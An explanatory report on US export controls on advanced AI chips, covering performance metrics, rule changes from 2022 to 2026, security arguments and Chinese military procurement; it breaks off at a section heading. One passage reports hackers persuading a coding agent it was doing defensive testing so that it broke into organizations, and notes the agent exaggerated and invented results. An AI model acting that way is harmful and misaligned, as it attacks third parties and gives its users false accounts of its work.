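# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips: How the Number and Performance of Chips Sold Affect National Security

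## What is an AI chip, and how does an export control restrict it?

An export control is a rule that requires a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain countries or companies, or for certain uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such rules to AI chips, the data-center processors that companies use to build and run advanced AI systems. The rules mainly target China, but they also cover other countries under a US arms embargo and, since November 2026, data centers elsewhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. They aim to slow China's development of competitive computing and AI, including for defense and intelligence, and to keep the American lead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

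The US government can restrict the performance of each chip, the number of chips a country receives, or who uses them. Most of the dispute over the controls is about how to combine these restrictions, which depends on facts about the hardware.

### What the chips do

The GAO, the US government's audit office, describes a chip as a small piece of semiconductor material, usually smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022 and 2023, has 80 billion transistors, which are tiny switches. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that AI chips are well suited to AI because they do a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once, while a laptop's processor handles varied instructions a few at a time. An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights,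 and running the model mostly means multiplying those numbers by the user's input. Nvidia originally built this type of chip for video games, but moved its investment toward AI after University of Toronto researchers used its chips in 2012 for AlexNet, a program that learned to recognize what is in a photograph.

AI companies use these chips for training and inference. To train a model, a developer runs examples through it, measures the errors, adjusts the weights to reduce them, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model for its users. A training run ends, but demand for inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers. The two now overlap, because developers also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts, and producing those attempts is inference.

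No single chip can train a large model in a useful time. The European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this threshold, which the largest models passed years ago. The H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training. If it sustained 40% of that speed, one chip would need almost 800 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand chips would need about a month, provided they could split the work without losing speed.

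Splitting the work among chips is the hard part. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. The chips then exchange and average their proposed changes to the weights, so they all start the next step with the same weights. Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers also spread a single copy across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A chip sits idle while it waits for data, so companies connect thousands of chips with very fast links and operate them as one machine, called a cluster.

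A chip therefore has three limits that matter for AI:

- Arithmetic speed is the number of operations the chip can do per second. US rules express it as total processing performance (TPP), which also takes account of how many bits each number has.
- Memory bandwidth is how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory.
- Interconnect bandwidth is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips.

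Training depends heavily on arithmetic speed and, in a large cluster, on the links between chips. Inference is often limited first by memory bandwidth. To produce each token (a word or part of one), a chip has to read all the weights in use from memory. If those weights take up 100 gigabytes, an Nvidia H200, whose memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second, can read them 48 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second by this method, however fast the arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by producing tokens for many users each time the chip reads the weights.

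A designer can reduce one of these figures without changing the others, and Nvidia has done so repeatedly for the Chinese market. After the 2022 controls, it offered the A800, a version of its A100 with the links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, a similar variant of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. When the United States restricted those two chips as well, Nvidia produced the H20, which has fewer computing cores but fast memory, making it good for inference but poor for training. The Congressional Research Service lists the whole series. A rule that tests only one figure allows chips that score low on that figure even if they perform well on the others.

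### Who makes them

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, both American, design AI chips but rely mainly on TSMC, a contract manufacturer whose most important factories are in Taiwan, to make them. An AI chip's processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the same package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Chip factories depend on specialized equipment, above all the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest patterns onto the silicon.

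CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, counts the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the places that hold key points in the supply chain. It argues that the success of the American strategy depends on whether allies adopt their own controls.

Chips are also scarce. ABC News reports that manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all lagged behind demand. A chip for a Chinese buyer may use factory time or memory that would otherwise have gone into a chip for an American buyer, so a larger sale can both increase China's supply and reduce America's.

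China's main alternative to imported AI chips is Huawei, which designs Ascend chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract manufacturer. Both are under US restrictions. The Congressional Research Service says that Huawei also used other design firms as go-betweens to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make Ascend chips. Some experts regard high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest constraint on China's own production. Changxin Memory Technologies leads the Chinese effort to make it.

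### How a US export control works

The legal basis for export controls on AI chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president regulate trade in "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed regulations and keeps a Commerce Control List of restricted goods and technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains this legal framework. AI chips come under entry 3A090 of the list, and the computers and servers that contain them under 4A090. Whether a seller needs a license for a listed item depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination, so a listing is not in itself a ban. Separate rules add license requirements for particular buyers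 and uses.

When a seller needs a license, the chance of approval depends largely on the standard that BIS and the other reviewing agencies apply. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant should expect a refusal. Some lawyers describe this standard as "effectively barring" the export, though BIS clarified in 2023 that it could still approve individual cases. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits and may still refuse it. The standard also affects whether companies apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review for China. BIS forecast about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal.

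The strict standard applies mainly to Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list changes from time to time. In 2023 it had 23 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way. Since November 2023 a seller has also needed a license to supply any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in D:5 or Macau, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026).

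TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss much of the trade. The regulations therefore also cover foreign-made goods with more than a minimal share of American content, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within one. The most far-reaching provision is the foreign direct product rule, which applies even to goods with no American content. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains that the rule depends on whether an item is the direct product of American software or technology, or of a plant or essential production equipment of American origin. If a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American machines, and the product and the customer fall within one of the rule's categories, the seller needs a US license even if the chip never enters the United States. BIS extended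 the rule in 2020 to companies making chips for Huawei, in 2022 to advanced computing, and in 2024 to more chipmaking equipment.

These controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology. A company can also rent time on a chip in someone else's data center and use it remotely, in which case only data crosses a border. BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity in this way, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule departs from that position for large-scale use by companies from D:5 countries.

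### Limits on performance, quantity and users

The January 2026 rule on the H200 is a convenient illustration, because it contains all three kinds of limit.

The rule limits performance per chip by allowing case-by-case review only for chips below set ceilings on total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth. Before each shipment leaves, an independent American laboratory must test samples in the United States to confirm the chips' specifications.

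The rule caps total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of the number shipped to U.S. customers for domestic use, so the cap rises with U.S. sales. If U.S. customers have received a million units of a chip, customers in China and Macau may receive up to 500,000.

The export control also limits who may buy or use the chips. The seller must certify that the sale does not break the rules against military users and uses. It must list any remote users from China and several other countries, and show that the buyer will screen its own customers.

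These limits control different things, and none can replace the others. A cluster's theoretical computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each, so a performance limit alone does not cap the total. A buyer who cannot get a fast chip can order two at half the speed and reach the same aggregate TPP, though the two will need more electricity, space and links between chips. In 2023, BIS added a test of performance relative to chip size so that buyers could not simply combine many smaller chips, but that test also applies to one chip at a time.

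A limit on the number of chips doesn't account for their performance, and 100,000 units of a new design may outperform several times as many old ones. Regulators can avoid this problem by capping aggregate TPP, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which never took effect as a licensing system, would have set allocations of total computing power for most countries. The November 2026 rule uses a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for a data center's service to companies from D:5 countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

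Limits on users are probably the hardest to enforce, although they look the most precise because they target the conduct that worries governments. BIS keeps an Entity List of organizations that need a license for items other buyers can get without one, and it names specific companies and subsidiaries. In November 2020 Huawei, which was on the list, sold its phone business Honor to a consortium with Chinese government ties. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. A seller's liability also depends largely on what it knew about the end use. Ansari argues more broadly that chip controls assume someone can check where a chip is and who is using it after the sale, but do not themselves provide a way to do so. Limits on performance or quantity require less of this knowledge because officials can check them before the chips leave.

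### Chronology, 2022–2026

The dates up to August 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service and the filings it cites. Later dates come from BIS, Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* and Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

- October 2022: BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the chip tests to catch the A800 and H800.
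- December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory to the controls on China.
- April 2025: The Trump administration requires a license for the H20.
- May 2025: The administration drops the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January.
- August 2025: BIS approves H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.
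- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review.
- November 18, 2026: Bloomberg reports that Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China.
- November 19, 2026: BIS's rule on remote access takes effect.

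## Why do governments treat computing power as a national security matter?

US officials first justified the chip controls by pointing out that China's armed forces and security services use advanced chips to design weapons, plan operations, gather intelligence and track citizens. Officials have since made the broader argument that computing power largely determines who can build and run the best AI, and that a country that leads in AI should become stronger militarily and economically.

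These arguments support different limits on the number of chips sold. A weapons laboratory can run its simulations on a few thousand chips, so only a very tight limit could stop it. Building leading AI models and running them for millions of users takes far more chips, so even a looser limit could slow that work.

### The official reasons

BIS explained its concerns when it issued the October 2022 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) lists these Chinese uses of advanced chips and supercomputers:

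- Weapons design and testing, including calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles.
- Military decisions, planning and logistics, which computing can make faster and more accurate.
- Autonomous military systems for radar, jamming and intercepting signals.
- Surveillance of citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

Most of the evidence in that explanation concerned supercomputers. BIS pointed to 28 Chinese organizations already on its Entity List. It had added four in 2015 over supercomputers it believed China used in work on nuclear explosives, and five more in 2019 over very fast computers with military users. BIS did not estimate how much American chips had improved any particular weapon.

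A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security put more weight on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) links these models to cyberattacks, automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems and guidance for hypersonic weapons. The bureau had also learned that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted chips. Its concern had widened from supercomputers in known weapons programs to commercial chips in any large data center.

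Some members of Congress want to treat AI chip exports like arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) describes a bill that would give Congress oversight of these exports, modeled on the review of foreign arms sales it has conducted since 1976.

US officials have given similar reasons for loosening and tightening controls on computing power. When the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain American technological superiority and said the conditions on sales should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power tightened the controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of stopping foreign actors from using American-based computing power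 to threaten national security. Officials can therefore agree that computing power is a security matter and still disagree about how much of it China can safely buy.

### From more chips to more power

The broader argument is that more compute gives a country better AI models or lets it use its models more widely, and that those models give it military, intelligence and economic advantages. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

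More compute leads fairly reliably to better models. Developers have found that a model's errors fall in a predictable way as they increase training compute, though each further improvement takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. A country with ten times the compute will probably have better models, but there is no evidence that they will be ten times better. More compute also lets researchers try more ideas. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favors strong controls, notes that Chinese AI companies themselves call the chip shortage their critical bottleneck. These companies have an interest in getting more chips, but they also know their own constraints. Better methods can make up for part of a shortage, as DeepSeek showed with the weakened H800.

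More computing power also lets a government use AI more widely. An intelligence agency that wants a model to examine every satellite image or intercepted call needs enough chips to run the model on each one, and twice the chips allow about twice the work. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, argue on these grounds that the United States should also limit China's ability to collect large numbers of less advanced chips. Those chips could still power military systems, intelligence analysis and industrial robots.

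Some lawmakers believe that an early lead would also grow by itself. At a January 2026 House hearing, covered in Responsible Statecraft's *Bipartisan outrage after Trump greenlights Nvidia chips to China*, the chairman, Brian Mast, argued that AI helps to improve other AI, so "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If he is right, a few months' advantage in compute could matter for decades. But a rival can also catch up by studying published methods and models, which advance its own research in the same way.

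The link from good models to military strength is probably the weakest. An army also needs sensors, data, weapons that can act on a model's output, and officers who trust that output. A country could lead in AI models and still be slow to put them into military use. Hacking is an exception, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself.

### Hacking as the best recent evidence

In September 2025, Anthropic, an American AI developer, detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then left an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work to it. The agent searched for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. It attacked about 30 organizations and succeeded against a few. It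 also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

Tests since then show fast improvement. In March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. Each full attempt cost about £65. Anthropic later said that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical vulnerabilities on its own in every major operating system and browser.

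The most useful test for the chip debate compared a Chinese model with American ones. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer publishes the weights so that others can run it. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
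|---|---|---|
| Tasks, out of 41, in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The results are strong evidence that more capable models are better at hacking and that the leading American models were well ahead in July. They are weaker evidence about how much chips matter, because the testers compared finished models, which also differ in their data and training methods. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once, although its developer is in a country under chip controls.

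At £65 each, a thousand attempts cost £65,000, which any government can afford. Chip limits can therefore do little to stop a state from running a hacking model it already has, except perhaps at enormous scale, though they can make it harder for China to train the best one. They would not have stopped the 2025 campaign, because the hackers used an American company's model.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because of their hacking ability. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

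Governments outside the United States and China have their own reason to worry about compute. Woodward and Rogoyski say those two countries account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, so most others depend on one of them for tools that may become part of their cyber defense. They think this danger lies mostly in the future, because most successful break-ins still result from basic security failures, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

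### Who supplies the Chinese military with AI?

Chip controls can affect China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), only if it uses AI that depends on those chips. Its purchasing records offer some evidence of whether it does. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

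They found the awards with keyword searches, then used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They counted a contract as AI-related if it supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, a broad definition that includes drones, translation systems, logistics software and virtual reality.

In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. The study examined the 338 that had won two or more, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent organizations where possible. Of these, 243 (72%) were "nontraditional vendors", the study's term for companies that do not report any state ownership. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. As a group, the nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutions did.

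The older defense companies still matter most for large projects. The average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a nontraditional vendor. Nontraditional vendors won about a quarter of the known contract value among the 338. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties.

The study is good evidence that the Chinese military buys AI from a wide range of suppliers, but it does not measure how much AI the military has. It covers only public notices, and secret contracts may look very different. The contracts with a stated price total $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of an annual defense budget of hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies that report no state ownership may also have hidden ties to the state. The notices rarely show whether the work needed restricted chips, so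 the study does not show how much a chip limit would hurt the military.

CSET's follow-up report, *China's Military AI Wish List*, describes the Chinese military's requests for systems that recognize people by their face or walk, recover deleted data, and create or detect deepfakes. The requests were unusually specific, probably to attract commercial companies that had not worked with the military before.

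### Why officials cannot easily separate civilian and military buyers

BIS applied the 2022 chip controls to every buyer in China, not only the military, because it is hard for sellers to know which chips will be put to military use. Earlier BIS rules on military uses generally applied only when a seller knew about the forbidden use. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to bring civilian companies and research into defense work, makes this harder to know.

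Controlling who uses the chips is also difficult. CNAS points out that a buyer can pass chips to someone else once they are in China, or buy them through a front company. Huawei used go-betweens to get chips from TSMC, probably including the chip designer Sophgo, which obtained nearly three million. A military user can also rent time on a civilian company's chips. The January 2026 rule relies on Chinese buyers to screen such customers, which CNAS considers unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services.

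Even perfect tracking of every chip would not fully separate civilian from military use, because the same AI model can serve both. A company can train a model for ordinary customers and later sell the army a version that summarizes intelligence reports. American companies do similar business with the Pentagon, and CNAS counts $800 million in contracts with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in McFaul and colleagues' data are not under US sanctions. BIS could add them to the Entity List, but thousands of organizations bid for this work and new ones can appear quickly. CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that one of the study's authors told the Wall Street Journal that the wide range of technologies involved shows the limits of America's ability to constrain China's military modernization.

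If officials cannot reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, they have to assume that part of every civilian sale may go to military use. This is the main reason to limit the performance and number of chips sold to the whole country. It also means that civilian users bear most of the burden.

### Objections to the security argument

Many weapons need little computing power. American scientists designed the first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s on machines far slower than a modern phone. Sullivan (2022), President Biden's national security adviser, said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that Western restrictions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He meant this as proof that export controls work, but it also shows that an army can keep fighting with ordinary chips.

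Weapons simulation needs more computing power, but still much less than frontier AI. BIS's definition of a supercomputer starts at 100 petaflops, or 10^17 operations per second, on the 64-bit numbers that physics simulations often use. An H100 can do at most about 6.7 × 10^13 of these operations per second, so about 1,500 H100s would reach the threshold in theory. China passed it in 2016 with the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer that uses Chinese processors.

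Supporters of the controls can reply that a weapon with a modest chip may still depend on a data center. Engineers can train a target-recognition model on thousands of chips and then load it onto a small chip in a drone. Better models, and more copies of them, also help with hacking and intelligence analysis. This is a good reply for AI, but it barely supports the original argument about nuclear weapons, because China already has enough computing power for a great deal of simulation.

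Another objection is that controls provoke retaliation. In late September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to many of their affiliates, which would have made it harder for those companies to buy through subsidiaries. On October 9 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets in cars, electronics and missiles. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule for a year, until November 9, 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) explains that China suspended its new controls in exchange and agreed to license exports of several other minerals, including gallium and germanium.

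Retaliation against export controls can itself damage national security if it cuts off materials that weapons makers need. Supporters of controls usually reply that a country that drops its controls whenever a rival threatens it will soon have none, and that controls can be useful in bargaining. Officials should still weigh the damage from retaliation against the benefit of each control, and a control with only a small effect on Chinese AI may not be worth it.

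Critics also say that the United States presents economic rivalry as a security matter. After the November 2026 rule, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Some American arguments do mix the two. Responsible Statecraft quotes a former US official who warned that H200 sales would help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones. The US government has also arranged to take 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, which does not reduce any security risk the chips pose.

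Supporters can reply that the Export Control Reform Act, an American law, states that national security requires the United States to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The controls also reduce Nvidia's sales, which makes them an odd way to protect American business. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) reports that the company opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and that leading senators from both parties warned of "draconian restrictions" that would help China. Still, the law's definition is so broad that it could justify a control on almost any successful industry, so the case for controlling AI chips in particular has to rest on what AI can do for an army, a spy agency or a hacker.

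### From a lead of two generations to the largest possible lead

Before 2022, American officials generally wanted to stay one or two generations ahead of China in key technologies, rather than make the gap as wide as possible. Phillips-Robins and Tan give the first Trump administration's 2018 restrictions on chipmaking equipment as an example. These covered only some of the newest machines and particular companies that officials considered threats. Lawfare's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* adds that the same administration licensed some older technology for Huawei and SMIC.

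In a speech on September 16, 2022, three weeks before the new controls, Sullivan called this approach a "sliding scale" and said it no longer suited the strategic situation. He argued that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" because advanced logic and memory chips support so many other technologies. In a later essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that the old policy had assumed China was running the same race a few steps behind.

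A sliding scale and a fixed limit have very different effects over time. Suppose each new generation doubles a chip's performance. A sliding scale with a two-generation delay always lets China buy chips with a quarter of the performance of the best American ones. If officials instead fix the limit at today's permitted level, the best chip China can buy falls to an eighth of the best American chip's performance after one more generation and a sixteenth after two. The Biden administration fixed its limit and then lowered it, so more chips became subject to control even as American technology improved.

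The second Trump administration partly returned to the older idea in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended sales of the H20 by calling it Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, and officials reportedly planned to sell China chips about 18 months behind the best available. But the January 2026 rule sets fixed ceilings, so the permitted level will not rise unless BIS changes the rule.

A lead in generations also does not measure quantity, and a buyer can make up for slower chips by ordering more of them. The old doctrine worked best for technologies in which the quality of each item mattered more than the number of items. Phillips-Robins and Tan argue that for AI, the United States should watch its lead in total compute as well.

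## How do the rules measure how good a chip is?

US export rules rate an AI chip mainly by its peak arithmetic speed, expressed as total processing performance (TPP). BIS has at various times combined that score with tests of the chip's links, size and memory. It has changed the tests repeatedly, usually after Nvidia designed a chip for China that passed them and was still good at something important.

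### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the current definition in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, so the speed on a chip's data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is how many bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one, but multiplying it takes more circuitry.

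Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware gets the same TPP by multiplying that speed, 989.5 trillion operations per second, by 16. The H20 does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 2,368, or 15% of the H200's.

These are theoretical maximums. BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and if a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. It also uses the speed for "dense" calculations, in which the chip multiplies every number. Nvidia advertises a "sparse" speed twice as high, which the chip reaches only when it can skip half of the model's weights because they are zero. Using the sparse speed for the H200 gives a TPP of about 31,700, which would wrongly put the chip over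 the 2026 ceiling of 21,000.

TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP because they contain the same processor, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that has argued for tighter chip controls. The H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the H100's five, and the stacks are a newer type. This makes its memory 43% faster, so it is better at inference.

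The table compares the main Nvidia chips in this dispute. The A800, H800 and H20 are the versions for China.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 600 |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | 400 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |

The link speeds count traffic in both directions, as the US rules do. Some references give only one direction, so SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists 450 gigabytes per second for the H100, while *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference page for engineers, lists about 900.

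### October 2022: arithmetic and links

The first rule restricted a chip only if its arithmetic score was 4,800 or more and its links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones, either of which scores 4,800.

Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, was barely over both thresholds. It does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 was far over both thresholds.

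Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing only the links, as it did with the A800 and H800. The rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster links, so slowing them with a software setting that the customer could reverse would not have been enough.

Both chips kept their full computing speed, and the H800's score was still more than three times the limit. For any job that fits on one chip, an H800 is as good as an H100. The slower links between chips matter most in training, but programmers can hide part of the delay by having the chips calculate while the data is moving. DeepSeek's use of the H800 showed that 400 gigabytes per second is fast enough for large clusters, so the link test did not work well.

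The 2022 text also had a drafting problem. It defined an operation's bit length as that of its longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits to avoid rounding errors, so a literal reading could make the score four times as high. Companies told BIS there were several ways to do the calculation. The 2023 definition counts only the inputs to the multiplication.

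### October 2023: performance density

A year later BIS dropped the link test, as the National Law Review notes, and restricted every data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

Removing the link test would have left a simple way around the rule. A designer could divide one powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and a buyer could put them back together in a data center. BIS therefore added a second measure:

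Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimeters

The H100's processor covers 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800. But each piece would also have a quarter of the area, so the density would still be 19.4, far above the new limit of 5.92.

The area includes only processor silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding a large piece of cheap silicon with older transistors to the package.

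The rule created two levels of control for data-center chips going to China:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License needed, refusal expected |
| 1,600 to below 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License needed, refusal expected |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Seller must notify BIS first |

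For chips in the last two rows, officials had 25 days to review the notice, and the seller could then ship unless officials objected. BIS treated chips for other uses, such as gaming, more leniently. Those with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, and faster ones needed only the notice.

The rule does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600, however dense they are. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance, for example, would have a TPP of 1,583 and would not be covered. BIS apparently judged that chips this small would be too awkward to combine, since a buyer would need ten of them, plus the links between them, to match one H100.

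Density is also a rough guide to what computing power costs. A large piece of silicon is expensive to make, and a low-density chip does little arithmetic for its size. A designer can always meet the density limit by using more silicon than the chip needs, but then the customer pays more for each unit of computing power.

### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast memory

Nvidia responded with the H20, a version of the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same large processor as the H100, so its density is only about 2.9, just under the 3.2 that would have required a notice at that TPP. The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notice.

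The 2023 rule did not limit memory or the links between chips, so Nvidia made both fast in the H20. The H20's links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same speed as the H100's and more than twice that of the H800's. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's.

A calculation shows how much this matters for inference. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For each token, a chip must read all the weights and do about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The H100's memory can deliver the weights 48 times a second, and the H20's 57 times. With a single user, the H20 is therefore about a fifth faster than the H100, although it has less than a sixth of the arithmetic speed.

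A chip's arithmetic speed matters more when it serves many users each time it reads the model's weights. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, producing about 2,100 tokens a second in total. The H100 passes that total at about 45 users and could in theory reach about 14,000 tokens a second with more users.

| 70-billion-weight model, theoretical maximum | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
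| Tokens per second, one user | 57 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, all users together | 2,100 | 14,000 |
| Seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt | 4.7 | 0.7 |

Real systems are slower than this, and the calculation leaves out some of the work. For every token, the chip must also read stored data about that user's conversation so far. It must do this separately for each user, so long conversations favor the chip with faster memory. Long prompts favor the H100 because a chip can process all the words of a prompt together, which takes a lot of arithmetic and little memory traffic.

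Training is closer to the prompt case, so the H20 is poorly suited to it. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic. Some Chinese companies may have trained models on them anyway. In Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, the Institute for Progress says that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility where it trained a large model, "very likely" in breach of a separate US rule on supercomputers. The think tank was arguing for restrictions on the H20 at the time.

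Chinese demand for the H20 was strong. TechPowerUp reports that a rush to adopt DeepSeek's models increased orders in early 2025, with Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance buying the most. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended on April 27, although the U.S. government began requiring an export license partway through. These sales show that a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP was worth billions of dollars to companies that mainly wanted to run models. Because Chinese buyers could not legally import an unrestricted chip, the sales do not show that the H20 was as good as one.

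### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

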